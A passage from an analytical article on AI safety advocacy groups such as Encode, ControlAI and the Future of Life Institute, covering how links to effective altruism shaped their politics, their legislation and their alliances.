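Encode is probably the best example of an AI safety group that began outside effective altruism. Sneha Revanur started it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. She came to AI through civil rights, not longtermism. Encode later sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, with much the same allies. SB 1047 failed despite Encode's independent origins, and SB 53 became law.

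They didn't protect Encode from questions about its backers either. In 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit from Musk, subpoenaed the group about its links to him. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI also demanded his private messages about SB 53, and he accused the company of trying to intimidate its critics. Sacks similarly called Humans First, which campaigns among Trump's supporters, a front for effective altruists. Opponents can still attach the movement's name, or another label, to a group that doesn't use it.

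ControlAI, which doesn't present itself as an effective altruist organisation, has had more success, getting 125 British lawmakers to sign its statement. It isn't clear that avoiding the name helped, because British politicians had heard much less about the movement than people in Washington had, and no comparable group approached the same lawmakers as an effective altruist organisation.

Old ties to effective altruism haven't always deterred allies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn helped to found in 2014, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it, though they agree on almost nothing else. A signature counts for much less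 than a vote in Congress, and both may have known little about Tallinn, but the institute's connections were easy to find.
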